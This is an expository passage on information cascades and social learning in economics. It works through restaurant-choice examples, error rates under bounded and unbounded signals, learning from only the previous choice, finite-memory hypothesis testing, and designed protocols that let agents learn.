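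Researchers disagree about whether cascades are typical. Smith and Sørensen argue in the New Palgrave entry that cascades are the exception, because the most popular continuous distributions, including the Gaussian and the uniform, do not produce them. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply in their 2021 survey that signals in many applied settings have a finite number of values, as when a friend answers "Yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because agents fail to learn for certain in both cases. However, Smith and Sørensen object strongly to an earlier dictionary entry by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, which stated that the inefficiency of cascades carries over to continuous signals. Whether it does depends on whether the signals are bounded, and continuous signals can be bounded or unbounded.

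### How often late diners are wrong

The social belief also gives the long-run chance of a mistake. If it settles at 70 per cent for A, everyone goes to A, and A is the wrong restaurant in 30 per cent of such lines.

Suppose signals are symmetric and bounded, so that private beliefs range from β to 1 − β. In a limit cascade, the social belief then settles at one of those two extremes, and the herd is wrong with probability β. If private beliefs are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, that probability is one third. An agent choosing alone would be wrong about 42 per cent of the time, so seeing an endless line of earlier choices reduces the chance of error by only about 8 percentage points. This makes the herd as accurate as a single agent with the strongest possible signal.

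In a true cascade, the social belief can jump past the boundary, so the herd is wrong less often than β. For example, in the binary model with 70 per cent tips, β is 0.3, but late diners are wrong only 15.5 per cent of the time under the own-tip rule and 24.7 per cent under the coin rule. If each restaurant is equally likely to be better at the outset, the chance of a mistake always ends up between β²/[β² + (1 − β)²] and β, where the lower bound comes from the limit on the social odds. The own-tip rule reaches the lower bound, and limit cascades reach the upper one. So late diners are wrong less often when choices stop revealing anything after a large jump in the social belief than when choices reveal less and less forever.

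The martingale of the odds gives the answer even when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose investors decide in turn whether to back a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The project gains 1.5 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Private beliefs that it is good are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Investors back it if they think the probability that it is good is above 40 per cent. The social odds that it is bad settle either at 0.75, where everyone invests, or at 3, where nobody does.

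If the project is good, the average of these odds must stay at 1, where it began. If π is the chance that everyone ends up investing, then

0.75π + 3(1 − π) = 1,

so π = 8/9. Settling at odds of 0.75 is 0.75 times as likely for a bad project as for a good one, so investors end up backing a bad project with probability 0.75 × 8/9 = 2/3. They reject only one good project in nine but back two bad ones in three, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

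### What if no signal is truly unbounded?

One objection to the theorem is that real evidence always has limited strength. A doctor's experience with a treatment may be very convincing, but only up to some finite limit. If all real signals are bounded, the theorem seems to imply that people always risk herding on the wrong choice, and its positive result for unbounded signals would never apply.

The long-run chance of a mistake is at most β, so if the strongest signals are right 99 per cent of the time, late diners are wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, a parameter α measures how informative the signal is, and private beliefs are spread evenly between (1 − α)/2 and (1 + α)/2. The long-run error is (1 − α)/2, which falls steadily to 0 as α approaches 1, where signals become unbounded. The theorem divides bounded from unbounded signals sharply only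 because it concerns whether the error is exactly 0.

This reply concerns diners very far down the line, and rare strong signals take a long time to have an effect. Suppose one diner in 10,000 is a critic whose tips are right 99.9 per cent of the time, everyone else's tips are right 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can tell who the critics are. Then β is 0.001, and late diners are almost never wrong. But the first diner might be a critic, so her choice is slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary tip. Every diner with an ordinary tip therefore copies her, and she is wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

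A wrong herd then lasts until a critic breaks it, which takes about 10,000 diners on average. The chance of a mistake is about 27 per cent for the thousandth diner, 11 per cent for the ten-thousandth and 0.1 per cent for the hundred-thousandth. For roughly the first 6,600 diners, the line does worse than it would if there were no critics and diners followed the own-tip rule.

The theorem also assumes that signals cost nothing. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if acquiring a signal has even a small cost, agents eventually stop acquiring them, and learning ends whether or not signals are bounded. When all private beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common and the social belief in A is x, a signal improves a diner's chance of being right by (1 − x)². If asking a friend for a tip is as bad for her as losing half a percentage point of that chance, asking stops being worthwhile once the first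 seven diners have all chosen A. Every later diner then goes to A without asking, and A is the wrong restaurant one time in sixteen.

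## What changes when each agent sees only the choice just before hers?

A diner sees only which restaurant the previous diner chose, but she still knows her place in line and how the others reason.

Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues (2007) studied this case in *Preliminary Results on Social Learning with Partial Observations*. They found that diners learn in probability if signals are unbounded but not if they are bounded, as Smith and Sørensen found for diners who see the full history. The proof has to be different, though, and the choices can behave differently.

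### Why the full-history proof fails

When diners see the full history, each sees every choice her predecessor saw, plus her predecessor's own. The social belief is a martingale because this evidence only accumulates. When each diner sees only the choice just before hers, the tenth sees the ninth's choice but not the eighth's, which the ninth did see, so evidence no longer accumulates from one diner to the next.

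Suppose signals make all private beliefs between 0 and 1 equally common, and the first diner goes to A. The second diner's social belief in A is 75 per cent, and she goes to A with probability 84.4 per cent. A third diner who sees both choices would have a social belief in A of 83.3 per cent after the second diner chooses A and 30 per cent after she chooses B. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each choice, is 75 per cent, as it must be for a martingale.

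If the third diner sees only the second diner's choice, her social belief is 81.25 per cent after a visit to A and 18.75 per cent after a visit to B. The weighted average is now 71.5 per cent, which is lower than 75 because the third diner does not know that the first one went to A.

Far down the line, the social belief can take only two values, one near 0 and one near 1. With these signals, the hundredth diner is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time, so the next diner's social belief in A is either 99.1 or 0.9 per cent. The belief jumps between the two values whenever a diner chooses a different restaurant from her predecessor, and no general theorem guarantees that the jumps stop.

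Suppose the first 99 diners go to A and the hundredth goes to B. If the next diner sees the full history, she puts the social odds in favour of B at just over 2 to 1. If she sees only the visit to B, she puts them at more than 100 to 1. Her reasoning is correct, because B is the better restaurant in 99 per cent of the lines whose hundredth diner goes there, but she can't see the 99 visits to A that make her line unusual.

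### The improvement principle

An argument based on copying replaces the martingale argument. An agent who always copies her predecessor is right exactly as often as her predecessor was. In fact, she goes against her predecessor's choice only when her own signal makes the other choice more likely to be right, so she must be right at least as often. The chance of a mistake therefore never rises from one agent to the next.

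Economists call this the improvement principle. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues trace versions of it to work by Banerjee and Fudenberg, by Smith and Sørensen, and by Gale and Kariv.

The principle alone does not prove that diners learn, because accuracy could keep rising by smaller and smaller steps and never pass 80 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out by finding a minimum size for each step. Suppose the predecessor is right with probability α. They show that the next diner is right with probability at least

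α + [(1 − α)²/8] × g,

where g is the smaller of two probabilities. One is the chance that a private belief in A falls below (1 − α)/2 when A is better. The other is the chance that it rises above (1 + α)/2 when B is better. Both are chances of a strong but misleading signal, and with unbounded signals both are positive for any α below 1.

Accuracy therefore cannot level off at 80 per cent. Near that level, each new diner would still raise accuracy by at least some fixed amount, so it would soon pass 80 per cent. The same holds for every level below 100 per cent, so the chance of a mistake must tend to 0.

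The guaranteed gain is far smaller than the actual one, but the proof requires only a positive gain. When all private beliefs are equally common and the predecessor is right 75 per cent of the time, the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.01 percentage points, while the actual gain is 6.25 points.

With bounded signals, the last stage of the argument fails. If choices were almost certain to be right, no signal would be strong enough to outweigh them, so everyone would copy and accuracy would stop rising before it reached 100 per cent.

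Lobel and colleagues acknowledge that Smith and Sørensen had already shown, in an unpublished 1998 paper, that unbounded signals lead to learning in a related model. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the engineers Papastavrou and Athans published an equivalent result for chains of sensors in 1990.

### When to copy and when not to

Lobel and colleagues also worked out the exact rule that a rational diner follows. Let r_A be the chance that her predecessor chose correctly if A is better, and r_B the chance if B is better. By Bayes' rule, the social odds in favour of A are r_A/(1 − r_B) if she sees her predecessor at A, and (1 − r_A)/r_B if she sees her predecessor at B.

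A diner chooses A when her private belief exceeds 1 minus the social belief. Two thresholds follow from this:

L = (1 − r_B) / (1 − r_B + r_A) and U = r_B / (r_B + 1 − r_A).

An agent goes to B if her private belief in A is below L and to A if it is above U, whatever her predecessor chose. If her belief lies between L and U, she copies her predecessor.

The thresholds depend on a diner's place in the line but not on anyone's choices, so everyone could calculate them in advance. When all private beliefs are equally common, the second diner's thresholds are 25 and 75 per cent, and she copies the first diner half the time. The third diner's thresholds are 18.75 and 81.25 per cent, and she copies the second 62.5 per cent of the time. The hundredth diner copies the one before her about 98 per cent of the time.

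### How the chance of a mistake falls

If signals are symmetric between the two restaurants, the n-th diner has the same chance x_n of being wrong whichever restaurant is better. The thresholds then become x_n and 1 − x_n.

Let m be the chance that the next diner would be wrong if she relied on her own signal alone, which is the smaller of q and 1 − q. She follows her signal if m is less than x_n, the chance that copying would be wrong, and copies if m is greater. Her chance of a mistake is therefore the smaller of m and x_n.

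Her signal therefore saves her x_n − m whenever m is below x_n, and nothing otherwise. To average this saving over all signals, note that m is at most t when the private belief is either at most t or at least 1 − t. For t below one half, this has probability 2F(t). The average saving is the area under that curve from 0 to x_n, which gives

x_{n+1} = x_n − 2 ∫ F(q) dq, with the integral running from 0 to x_n.

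Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) prove this formula in their *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"*. The formula reduces a problem about beliefs and inference to computing a sequence.

The error x_n falls until the integral is 0. With unbounded signals, F is positive everywhere above 0, so x_n can settle only at 0. With bounded signals, F is 0 up to β, so x_n stops falling when it gets down to β.

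When all private beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common, F(q) = q and the formula becomes x_{n+1} = x_n − x_n². The first diner is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the second 18.75 per cent, the third 15.2 per cent and the fourth 12.9 per cent.

Now suppose private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Then F(q) = (q − 0.2)/0.6 in that range, and

x_{n+1} = x_n − (x_n − 0.2)²/0.6.

The errors are 35, 31.25 and 29.1 per cent for the first three diners, and they fall towards 20 per cent. Each diner's error exceeds 20 per cent by exactly 0.6 times the error of the diner in the same place when beliefs run from 0 to 1.

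The table also includes tips that are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Chance that a diner is wrong | Private beliefs from 0 to 1 | Private beliefs from 0.2 to 0.8 | 70 per cent tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st diner | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| 2nd | 18.8% | 31.3% | 30% |
| 3rd | 15.2% | 29.1% | 30% |
| 4th | 12.9% | 27.7% | 30% |
| 10th | 6.9% | 24.2% | 30% |
| 100th | 0.9% | 20.6% | 30% |
| Long run | 0% | 20% | 30% |
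| Long run with full history | 0% | 20% | 24.7% (coin rule) or 15.5% (own-tip rule) |

In the first two columns, diners who see only one choice do as well in the long run as diners who see everything. This is surprising for the bounded signals, since the ten-thousandth diner sees 9,998 more choices with the full history. But those choices form a limit cascade, so together they end up giving no more evidence than one signal of the greatest possible strength, which is also how much a single late choice gives.

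Lobel and colleagues show that the long-run error is β whenever signals are symmetric and bounded and have a density. Seeing the whole history therefore improves long-run accuracy only when it leads to a true cascade, where the error is below β. How fast errors vanish is a separate question, but Rosenberg and Vieille found that learning is efficient either both when agents see the whole history and when they see only the previous choice, or in neither case.

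### Why 70 per cent tips never add up

When tips are right 70 per cent of the time, later diners do no better than the first. The second diner is indifferent if her tip disagrees with the choice she sees, just as with full history, and she is right 70 per cent of the time however she breaks the tie. The third diner is in the same position, and so is everyone after her.

The tie rule affects the pattern of choices but not their accuracy. If indifferent diners follow their own tips, every diner does so, and neighbours in the line choose differently 42 per cent of the time. If indifferent diners copy the diner before them, everyone chooses the same restaurant as the first diner.

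A diner who sees only one choice never gets to add two visits together, as diners with full history do.

These results assume that the tie rule treats the two restaurants alike. If indifferent diners always go to A instead, the second diner is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but 91 per cent of the time if A is better and 49 per cent if B is. She goes to B only when both her tip and the first diner's favour it, so her visit to B now reveals two tips. The third diner goes to A only if the second did and her own tip favours A, and she is right 74.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy climbs towards 75.3 per cent for later diners, which is also what full history gives under this tie rule.

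### When one state is easier to detect

Asymmetry can also come from the signals. In an example by Lobel and colleagues, a diner's private belief in A is either 10 or 70 per cent, so she gets either strong evidence for B or fairly weak evidence for A. She gets the evidence for A 93.3 per cent of the time if A is better and 40 per cent of the time if B is better. The first diner is right 76.7 per cent of the time on average.

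The second and third diners go to B if they have strong evidence for it, and copy otherwise. The third diner is at A only if none of the first three had strong evidence for B. This happens 81.3 per cent of the time if A is better and 6.4 per cent if B is, so seeing her at A gives odds of almost 13 to 1 in favour of A. If the fourth diner has strong evidence for B, it divides these odds by 9, which still leaves A more likely. If she sees the third diner at B, evidence for A is too weak to change her choice. From the fourth diner on, everyone copies.

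The agents' accuracy then stays at 87.5 per cent. This is well above the lowest accuracy at which everyone could rationally copy with these beliefs, which is 76.7 per cent. With symmetric signals, accuracy only reaches the minimum needed for everyone to copy rationally.

The difference is how much the next diner can learn from one choice. Here, she can infer three signals from the third diner's visit to A. With symmetric signals, any visit might come soon after a switch from one restaurant to the other.

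Seeing the full history still helps a little in this example, raising long-run accuracy to about 90 per cent. If the first three diners choose A, A and B, a fourth who sees all three choices still uses her own signal, while one who sees only the third choice follows it.

### If looking has a price

The improvement principle assumes that a diner can see her predecessor's choice for free. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, Song (2018) lets agents decide, after receiving their signals, whether to pay to see earlier choices. He finds that seeing one recent choice is then not enough for learning, even with unbounded signals.

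The error formula shows why. Suppose all private beliefs are equally common, and looking is as bad for a diner as losing k from her chance of being right. She looks only if that would cut her chance of a mistake by more than k. Diners with m between x_n and x_n + k would have benefited from copying but do not look, and their extra mistakes add k² to the average:

x_{n+1} = x_n − x_n² + k².

If looking at the previous choice costs a diner k, measured in accuracy, the error rate falls to k and stays there. At a cost of 5 percentage points, late diners are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The errors persist because there are always some diners who trust a strong but misleading signal without looking, and a diner who sees only one choice may be seeing one of theirs. Song shows that agents who pay to look can still learn the truth in the long run, but only if the number of earlier choices they can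 look at grows without limit.

### A model in which choices never settle

Whether the choices in a single line ever settle is a separate question from how often a diner far down the line is right. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Observational learning under imperfect information*, conclude that they do not settle when each agent sees only the previous choice. In their model, choices keep switching forever, although the stretches of uniform behaviour get longer and the switches rarer.

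Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) set the model out with convenient numbers in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, which also reports laboratory tests of it. Each agent's signal is a number drawn at random between −10 and 10. Choice A is correct if the sum of everyone's signals is positive, and B is correct if it is negative. This setup is unusual because each signal is part of the fact the agents are trying to learn, rather than evidence about a separate fact, as a tip about a restaurant is.

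An agent adds her own signal to her estimate of the sum of the earlier signals and chooses A if the total is positive. Let c_n be the n-th agent's estimate after she sees a choice of A. By symmetry, her estimate after seeing a choice of B is −c_n. She copies her predecessor if her signal lies between −c_n and c_n.

The first agent has seen nothing, so c_1 is 0 and she chooses A if her signal is positive. The average positive signal is 5, so c_2 is 5. In general,

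c_{n+1} = 5 + c_n²/20,

which gives 5, 6.25, 6.95, 7.42 and so on, rising towards 10 without ever reaching it. The range of signals that lead to copying therefore widens with every agent, but a signal outside it is always possible.

The chance that the n-th agent goes against her predecessor is (10 − c_n)/20. For the second, third, fourth and fifth agents, this is 25, 18.75, 15.2 and 12.9 per cent, the same as the error rates of the first four diners when all private beliefs are equally common. The match is exact for every later agent too. If s_n is the chance of a switch, the formula for c_n becomes s_{n+1} = s_n − s_n², which the diners' error rates also follow.

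For large n, this chance is close to 1/n, so the chances add up to infinity. The switches are also independent, because each depends only on the size of a new signal. Therefore, infinitely many of them happen with probability 1.

The stretches between switches get longer as more agents choose. By the same numbers, the chance that nobody switches between the n-th agent and the 2n-th is about one half when n is large. The current choice therefore has about an even chance of lasting another thousand agents after the first thousand, and another million after the first million.

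This copying does little to help agents in a long line. With a hundred agents, the sum of the signals is typically about 58 above or below zero, but seeing a predecessor choose A raises the expected sum by less than 10.

### Do choices settle in the standard model?

In the restaurant model, the state is fixed before anyone arrives, and a strong signal is more likely to be right than wrong. Switches towards the better restaurant are therefore more common than switches away from it, so the two kinds need separate calculations.

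Suppose A is better and the n-th diner is there. The next diner leaves for B if her private belief in A is below x_n. When all private beliefs are equally common, this has probability x_n² if A is better, which equals the fall in the error at that step, x_n − x_{n+1}. Since the errors fall from 25 per cent to 0, these probabilities add up to 0.25 over the infinite line. The expected number of times anyone leaves the better restaurant for the worse one is even smaller, about 0.22.

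A diner whose predecessor is at B switches to A with probability 2x_n − x_n², or about 2/n for large n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so no line stays at B for ever. With probability 1, the diners switch only finitely many times, not endlessly as in Çelen and Kariv's model, and from some point on they all choose the better restaurant.

This conclusion holds for many other unbounded signals. Suppose F(q) behaves like aq^α near 0, for some positive a and α. The chance of a switch from right to wrong is then about α times the fall in the error at that step. These falls have a finite sum, so the chances do too. With Gaussian signals, very strong evidence is rarer than in this case, and a factor that grows like the logarithm of 1/x_n replaces α. The chances still have a finite sum.

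If strong signals are rare enough, the sum becomes infinite. One example is F(q) = ½e^(2 − 1/q) for q up to one half, with the matching shape above it. Signals are unbounded, so the error goes to 0. But the factor is about 1/x_n, and the sum of (x_n − x_{n+1})/x_n grows without bound as x_n falls to 0. Diners leave the better restaurant infinitely often, at ever longer intervals, so they learn in probability but not almost surely. This cannot happen when diners see the full history.

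With bounded signals, endless switching is the rule. Suppose signals are symmetric and F is continuous, and let y_n be the gap between the error and its limit, x_n − β. Every private belief is at least β, so the chance that a diner with a belief below x_n turns up when A is better is at least 2βF(x_n). The fall in the error is at most 2y_nF(x_n). The chance of a switch from right to wrong is therefore at least

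β × (y_n − y_{n+1})/y_n.

The gap y_n shrinks to 0 without reaching it, so these chances add up to infinity. Switches in the other direction are at least as likely. Every line therefore keeps switching between the two restaurants forever.

When private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the nth diner chooses differently from her predecessor with probability about 0.4/n if he is at the better restaurant and 1.6/n if he is at the worse one. Making the line ten times as long adds only about one and a half switches on average, whether it grows from a hundred diners to a thousand or from a million to ten million.

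With these signals, a diner far down the line chooses the worse restaurant 20 per cent of the time, whether she sees the full history or only the choice just before hers. When diners see the full history, one line in five settles permanently on the worse restaurant, whereas when they see only the previous choice, every line keeps switching between the two restaurants for ever.

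## Could agents with weak signals learn by following agreed rules?

So far each diner has tried only to be right herself. With bounded signals, such diners fail to learn, whether they see one earlier choice or all of them. Suppose instead that the diners agree beforehand on a rule for each place in the line, and everyone follows it even against her own best judgement. The rule determines which restaurant a diner chooses for each combination of tip and earlier choices, and it may include a coin toss. Drakopoulos and colleagues found that agreed rules can produce learning in probability from bounded signals if each diner sees the last two choices, but not if she sees only the last one.

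### A memory with only a few values

Statisticians first studied this problem in a different form. One person receives an endless series of tips, but her memory can hold only one of m values. After each tip, she updates the value using only the old value and the new tip, and she guesses which restaurant is better from the value alone. If m is 2, the value can record only her current guess, so each update is like the decision of a diner who has one tip and sees one earlier choice.

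Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the smallest long-run chance of a mistake when the updating rule never changes. Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio a signal can have, divided by the smallest. If the two states are equally likely at the outset, the limit is

1 / [γ^((m−1)/2) + 1].

A tip that is right 70 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of either 7/3 or 3/7, so γ is (7/3)², or about 5.4. With m = 2, the limit is 1/(7/3 + 1), or 30 per cent. Someone who remembers only her last guess is therefore no more accurate after a million tips than after one. The limit falls to 15.5 per cent with three values, 7.3 per cent with four and 3.3 per cent with five.

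For any symmetric bounded signal, γ is ((1 − β)/β)², and the lowest long-run error possible with two values is β. When signals have a density, self-interested diners who see one choice also end up with an error of β, so no fixed rule could improve on their long-run accuracy.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* sketches the proof. For each value the memory can hold, the proof takes the ratio between how often the memory holds it when A is better and how often when B is better. When the values are ranked by this ratio, neighbouring ratios differ by a factor of at most γ. The largest and smallest ratios therefore differ by a factor of at most γ^(m−1), which limits how much evidence any value can provide.

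Hellman and Cover come close to the limit by putting the memory's values in a row. A tip for A moves the memory one step up, and a tip for B moves it one step down. At either end, a tip pointing the other way moves the memory back with only a very small probability. The memory therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, where the evidence is strongest. With three values and 70 per cent tips, it is at the correct end (7/3)² times as often as at the wrong one, which gives the 15.5 per cent error.

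*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any memory size there are problems in which every rule of that size without a coin is barely better than guessing, while a two-value rule with a coin is almost always right. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extended the limit to adversarial problems, in which each hypothesis allows a whole set of signal distributions. Its rule needs at most one more memory value than the best possible rule with the same error.

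### Rules that change over time

A rule that depends on how many tips have arrived can bring the error to 0, but a fixed rule cannot. Cover's 1969 rule uses four memory values to record the current guess and whether a run of identical tips is still unbroken. It divides the tips into blocks that alternately test for A and for B. In a block that tests for A, the guess changes to A only if every tip in the block favours A.

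The blocks get longer very slowly. With 70 per cent tips, the i-th block of each kind can contain about log₂ i tips. If A is better, the tips in the i-th test for A all favour A with probability about i^(−0.51), and the tips in the i-th test for B all favour B with probability about i^(−1.74). The probabilities for A add up to infinity, so tests for A succeed infinitely often. The probabilities for B have a finite sum, so tests for B succeed only finitely often, and from some point on the guess is always A.

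Hirschler and Cover (1975), in *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter*, state that the four-value rule makes only finitely many errors with probability one. Koplowitz (1975), in *Necessary and sufficient memory size for m-hypothesis testing*, then found that three values are enough to bring the chance of a mistake to 0, but two are not.

These rules assume that the person always knows how many tips have come, but counting tips forever would itself require unlimited memory. This is less of a problem for diners in a line, because each needs to know only her own place.

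### Why the mistakes never stop

Cover's person could record the progress of a run in her memory without changing her guess, but a diner can pass on information only through her choice of restaurant, which also has to be the right one. Drakopoulos and colleagues proved that this makes almost-sure learning impossible with bounded signals, whatever rules the diners follow, even if every diner sees the full history.

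Suppose that some rules achieved it, and that A is better. Every line would then consist of a finite beginning followed by visits to A forever. All such lines can be listed one by one, and their probabilities would add up to 1, so at least one particular line, with every choice specified, would have a positive probability. At each place in that line, the next diner has some chance of departing from it. These chances must have a finite sum, or someone would depart with probability 1.

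Now suppose that B is better. Because tips are right 70 per cent of the time, a diner who sees the same earlier choices is at most 7/3 times as likely to make any particular choice as when A is better. The chances of departing from the line are therefore at most 7/3 times as large as before, and their sum is still finite. So the same line has a positive probability when B is better too, and everyone in it ends up at A.

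The best that agreed rules can achieve with bounded signals is therefore learning in probability, where mistakes become rarer but never stop.

### Why one earlier choice is not enough

If each diner sees only the previous diner's choice, even learning in probability is impossible. Koplowitz's result implies this for signals with two values, and Drakopoulos and colleagues proved it for all bounded signals.

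Their proof treats the line as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. The chain is at either A or B, and it switches whenever a diner goes against her predecessor. It has two versions, one for each state of the world, and the bound on signals limits how much the chance of a switch can differ between them. With 70 per cent tips, any given switch is at most 7/3 times as likely in one version as in the other.

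Suppose the diners did learn in probability. Switches from B to A and from A to B must then both continue forever, because if the chances of either kind of switch had a finite sum, the choices would eventually settle and learning would be almost sure. But when B is better, the chance that the nth diner switches from B to A must shrink to 0 as n grows.

One can therefore divide the line into blocks so that, within each block, the chances of switching from B to A when B is better add up to about a quarter. If diners often switch from A to B in such a block, then when A is better there is a fair chance that the line leaves A and is still at B when the block ends. If they rarely do, then when B is better there is a fair chance that the line moves to A and stays there. Either way, the chance of a mistake at the end of the block has a fixed minimum above 0, so it cannot tend to 0. With 70 per cent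 tips, the minimum in the proof is about 1.6 per cent.

The real error is probably far higher, since the proof needs only some positive number. But rules that depend on a diner's place can do better than the 30 per cent limit for fixed rules. Diners who always break ties in favour of A, for example, have an error of 24.7 per cent.

This result depends on signals being bounded. Drakopoulos and colleagues credit Cover with showing that when signals are unbounded, agents following designed rules can learn the truth almost surely even if each sees only one earlier choice. *Finite-memory hypothesis testing with semi-bounded likelihood ratio* (1997) shows that if signals are unbounded for only one of the two states, a two-value memory can still converge to the truth, almost surely in one state but only in probability in the other.

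### How two earlier choices can be enough

When each diner sees only the previous diner's choice, the line fails because each switch depends on a single tip. For correct switches to be far more common than wrong ones, diners must switch only after several tips in a row, so they need a way to keep track of the run. They can do this if they see the last two choices. If the two match, that choice is the line's current guess, and if they differ, a test is under way.

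Drakopoulos and colleagues built their rules on this idea. The first two diners go to B whatever their tips. The rules divide the rest of the line into rounds. Each round has one block of diners that can move the line from B to A and one block that can move it from A to B. After each block, one diner copies the diner before her, so the last two choices agree when the next block starts.

Take a block that can move the line to A. If the line is already at A, everyone in the block goes to A. If it is at B, the first diner goes to A only if her tip favours A and a coin also comes up heads, which in round m has probability 1/m. Her visit to A starts what the paper calls a searching phase. The other diners in the block follow these rules:

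| Last two choices, in order | What the diner does |
|---|---|
| B, B | goes to B |
| B, A | goes to B |
| A, B | goes to A if her tip favours A, otherwise to B |
| A, A | goes to A |

During a search the choices alternate, and every other diner uses her tip. Suppose a block has five diners. If the first, third and fifth all have tips for A, the choices are A, B, A, B, A. The next diner copies the fifth, so the line moves to A. If the third diner's tip favours B instead, the choices are A, B, B, B, B, and the line stays at B. The blocks that can move the line to B work the same way, with the restaurants reversed.

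In general, a block of 2k − 1 diners moves the line only if k tips in a row agree. With 70 per cent tips, the chance that the line moves from B to A in round m is

0.7^k/m if A is better, and 0.3^k/m if B is better.

The construction sets k to about log₂(ln m), rounded up, which gives three tips in the thousandth round and four in the millionth. The two chances are then roughly 1/[m(ln m)^0.51] and 1/[m(ln m)^1.74]. By a standard result in calculus, the sum of 1/[m(ln m)^α] over all m is infinite if α is at most 1 and finite if α is greater than 1. Moves towards the better restaurant therefore keep happening as long as the line is at the worse one, while wrong moves happen only finitely often. With probability 1, the line's guess between searches eventually settles on the better restaurant.

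The blocks have to be this short. If k grew like ln m, as in Cover's rule, then with the factor of 1/m even the chances of a correct move would add up to a finite number, and the line could stay at the wrong restaurant forever. Cover did not need the factor of 1/m, because his tests did not disturb the guess. Here, every search sends some diners to the wrong restaurant, so searches have to become rare for each diner's chance of a mistake to tend to 0. The sum of 1/m is infinite, so the searches still never stop.

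The same rules work for other signals. A diner whose signal varies in strength can note only which state it favours, and one who sees more than two earlier choices can use two and ignore the others.

Learning under these rules is extremely slow, and Drakopoulos and colleagues describe their scheme as only of theoretical interest. With 70 per cent tips, the line's guess is still wrong about 12 per cent of the time after roughly 12,000 diners and 5 per cent after 16 million. Under the own-tip rule, self-interested diners who see the full history reach an error rate of 15.5 per cent within the first ten or so diners. The designed line needs about 1,800 diners to match that, but it keeps improving afterwards.

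### What if diners care about those behind them?

Nobody would follow these rules out of self-interest. A diner who cares about later diners might follow them, since she has a reason to reveal her tip. Drakopoulos and colleagues therefore give each diner a payoff that counts her own success and that of everyone after her. Each later diner's success counts δ times as much as the previous diner's, where δ is less than 1. They look for equilibria, sets of rules in which no diner could do better by changing only her own rule.

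They found that learning fails in every equilibrium, for every δ below 1 and for any fixed number of visible predecessors. Suppose the diners did learn. A diner far down the line who sees only visits to A would then be almost certain that A is better, whatever her own tip. She would also expect the diners after her to go to A for a very long time if she does. With δ = 0.9, going to A would bring her close to the highest possible payoff, 10. If she went to B, her own choice would almost certainly be wrong, and the later diners' choices could add at most 9 to her payoff. She would therefore go to A, and so would everyone after her.

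From that point on, the choices would never change. The diners would have learned almost surely, which is impossible with bounded signals. The better the diners learned, the less each could add by revealing her tip, but choosing the wrong restaurant would still be about as bad for her as before.

A planner who chose all the diners' rules at once, instead of letting each diner take the others' rules as given, would have the same difficulty if she valued later diners less. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) studies such a planner when everyone sees the full history. The range of social beliefs at which diners should ignore their signals narrows as later diners count for more, but it never disappears. An early version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 1997), had already concluded that wrong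 herds still occur.

With 70 per cent tips and δ = 0.9, the best plan is for diners to follow their own tips until one restaurant leads by three visits instead of two, which lowers the long-run error from 15.5 to 7.3 per cent. With δ = 0.99, the best lead is six visits and the error is 0.6 per cent. A higher δ makes wrong herds rarer, but no δ below 1 removes them, because at some point the benefit to later diners of one more revealed tip is smaller than the loss to the diner who reveals it.

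In the planner's solution, diners sometimes have to go against the choice that looks best to them. Smith and colleagues show that a planner could get them to do this by rewarding each diner whose successor copies her.

### Rules for diners who see everything

Agreed rules are much simpler when everyone sees the full history. *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Cheng, Hann-Caruthers and Tamuz, 2018) describes one, credited to Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the i-th diner follows her own tip with probability 1/i and otherwise makes the choice that looks best to her. These probabilities shrink to 0, so the sacrifice each diner makes becomes negligible, but their sum is infinite, so diners never stop revealing new tips.

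Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, worked out the best probabilities for this kind of rule. They call a diner who follows her own tip a revealer. Later diners know how likely each diner was to be a revealer, but not who was one, so they can learn only from the revealers who leave the crowd. If the crowd is at the wrong restaurant, 70 per cent of the revealers leave it, but if it is at the right one, only 30 per cent do. By counting the departures, later diners can eventually tell whether the crowd is right.

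The chance that the t-th diner is a revealer should be c/t for some constant c. If c is too small, there is too little evidence to correct a wrong crowd, and if it is too large, the revealers make too many mistakes. The paper's formula gives a best value of about 23.8 for 70 per cent tips. The chance of a mistake then falls roughly as 7.2/t, and late in the line nearly all mistakes come from revealers with bad tips. About 280 of the first million diners would be revealers. Because the sum of 7.2/t is infinite, the rule again achieves only learning in probability.

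Peres and colleagues relate their rule to two earlier proposals. Bernardo and Welch studied groups that include overconfident "entrepreneurs". The group can learn if the entrepreneurs rely only on their own signals, but wrong cascades remain possible if they give some weight to what others did. Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggested that the best share of entrepreneurs shrinks as the group grows, and the 2017 result implies that the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Sgroi proposed having the first few agents act as "guinea pigs" who follow their own signals, much like Banerjee's diners who choose without seeing one another. A fixed number of guinea pigs leaves a fixed chance of error, so their number must also grow with the length of the line.

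Cheng and colleagues asked whether diners could learn without tossing coins. For the chance of a mistake to tend to 0 for everyone, each diner's chance of having to reveal her tip must shrink further down the line. If diners 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on always followed their own tips, everyone else would learn, but those diners would be wrong 30 per cent of the time however long the line became. Without coins, something else must make it uncertain who will reveal a tip.

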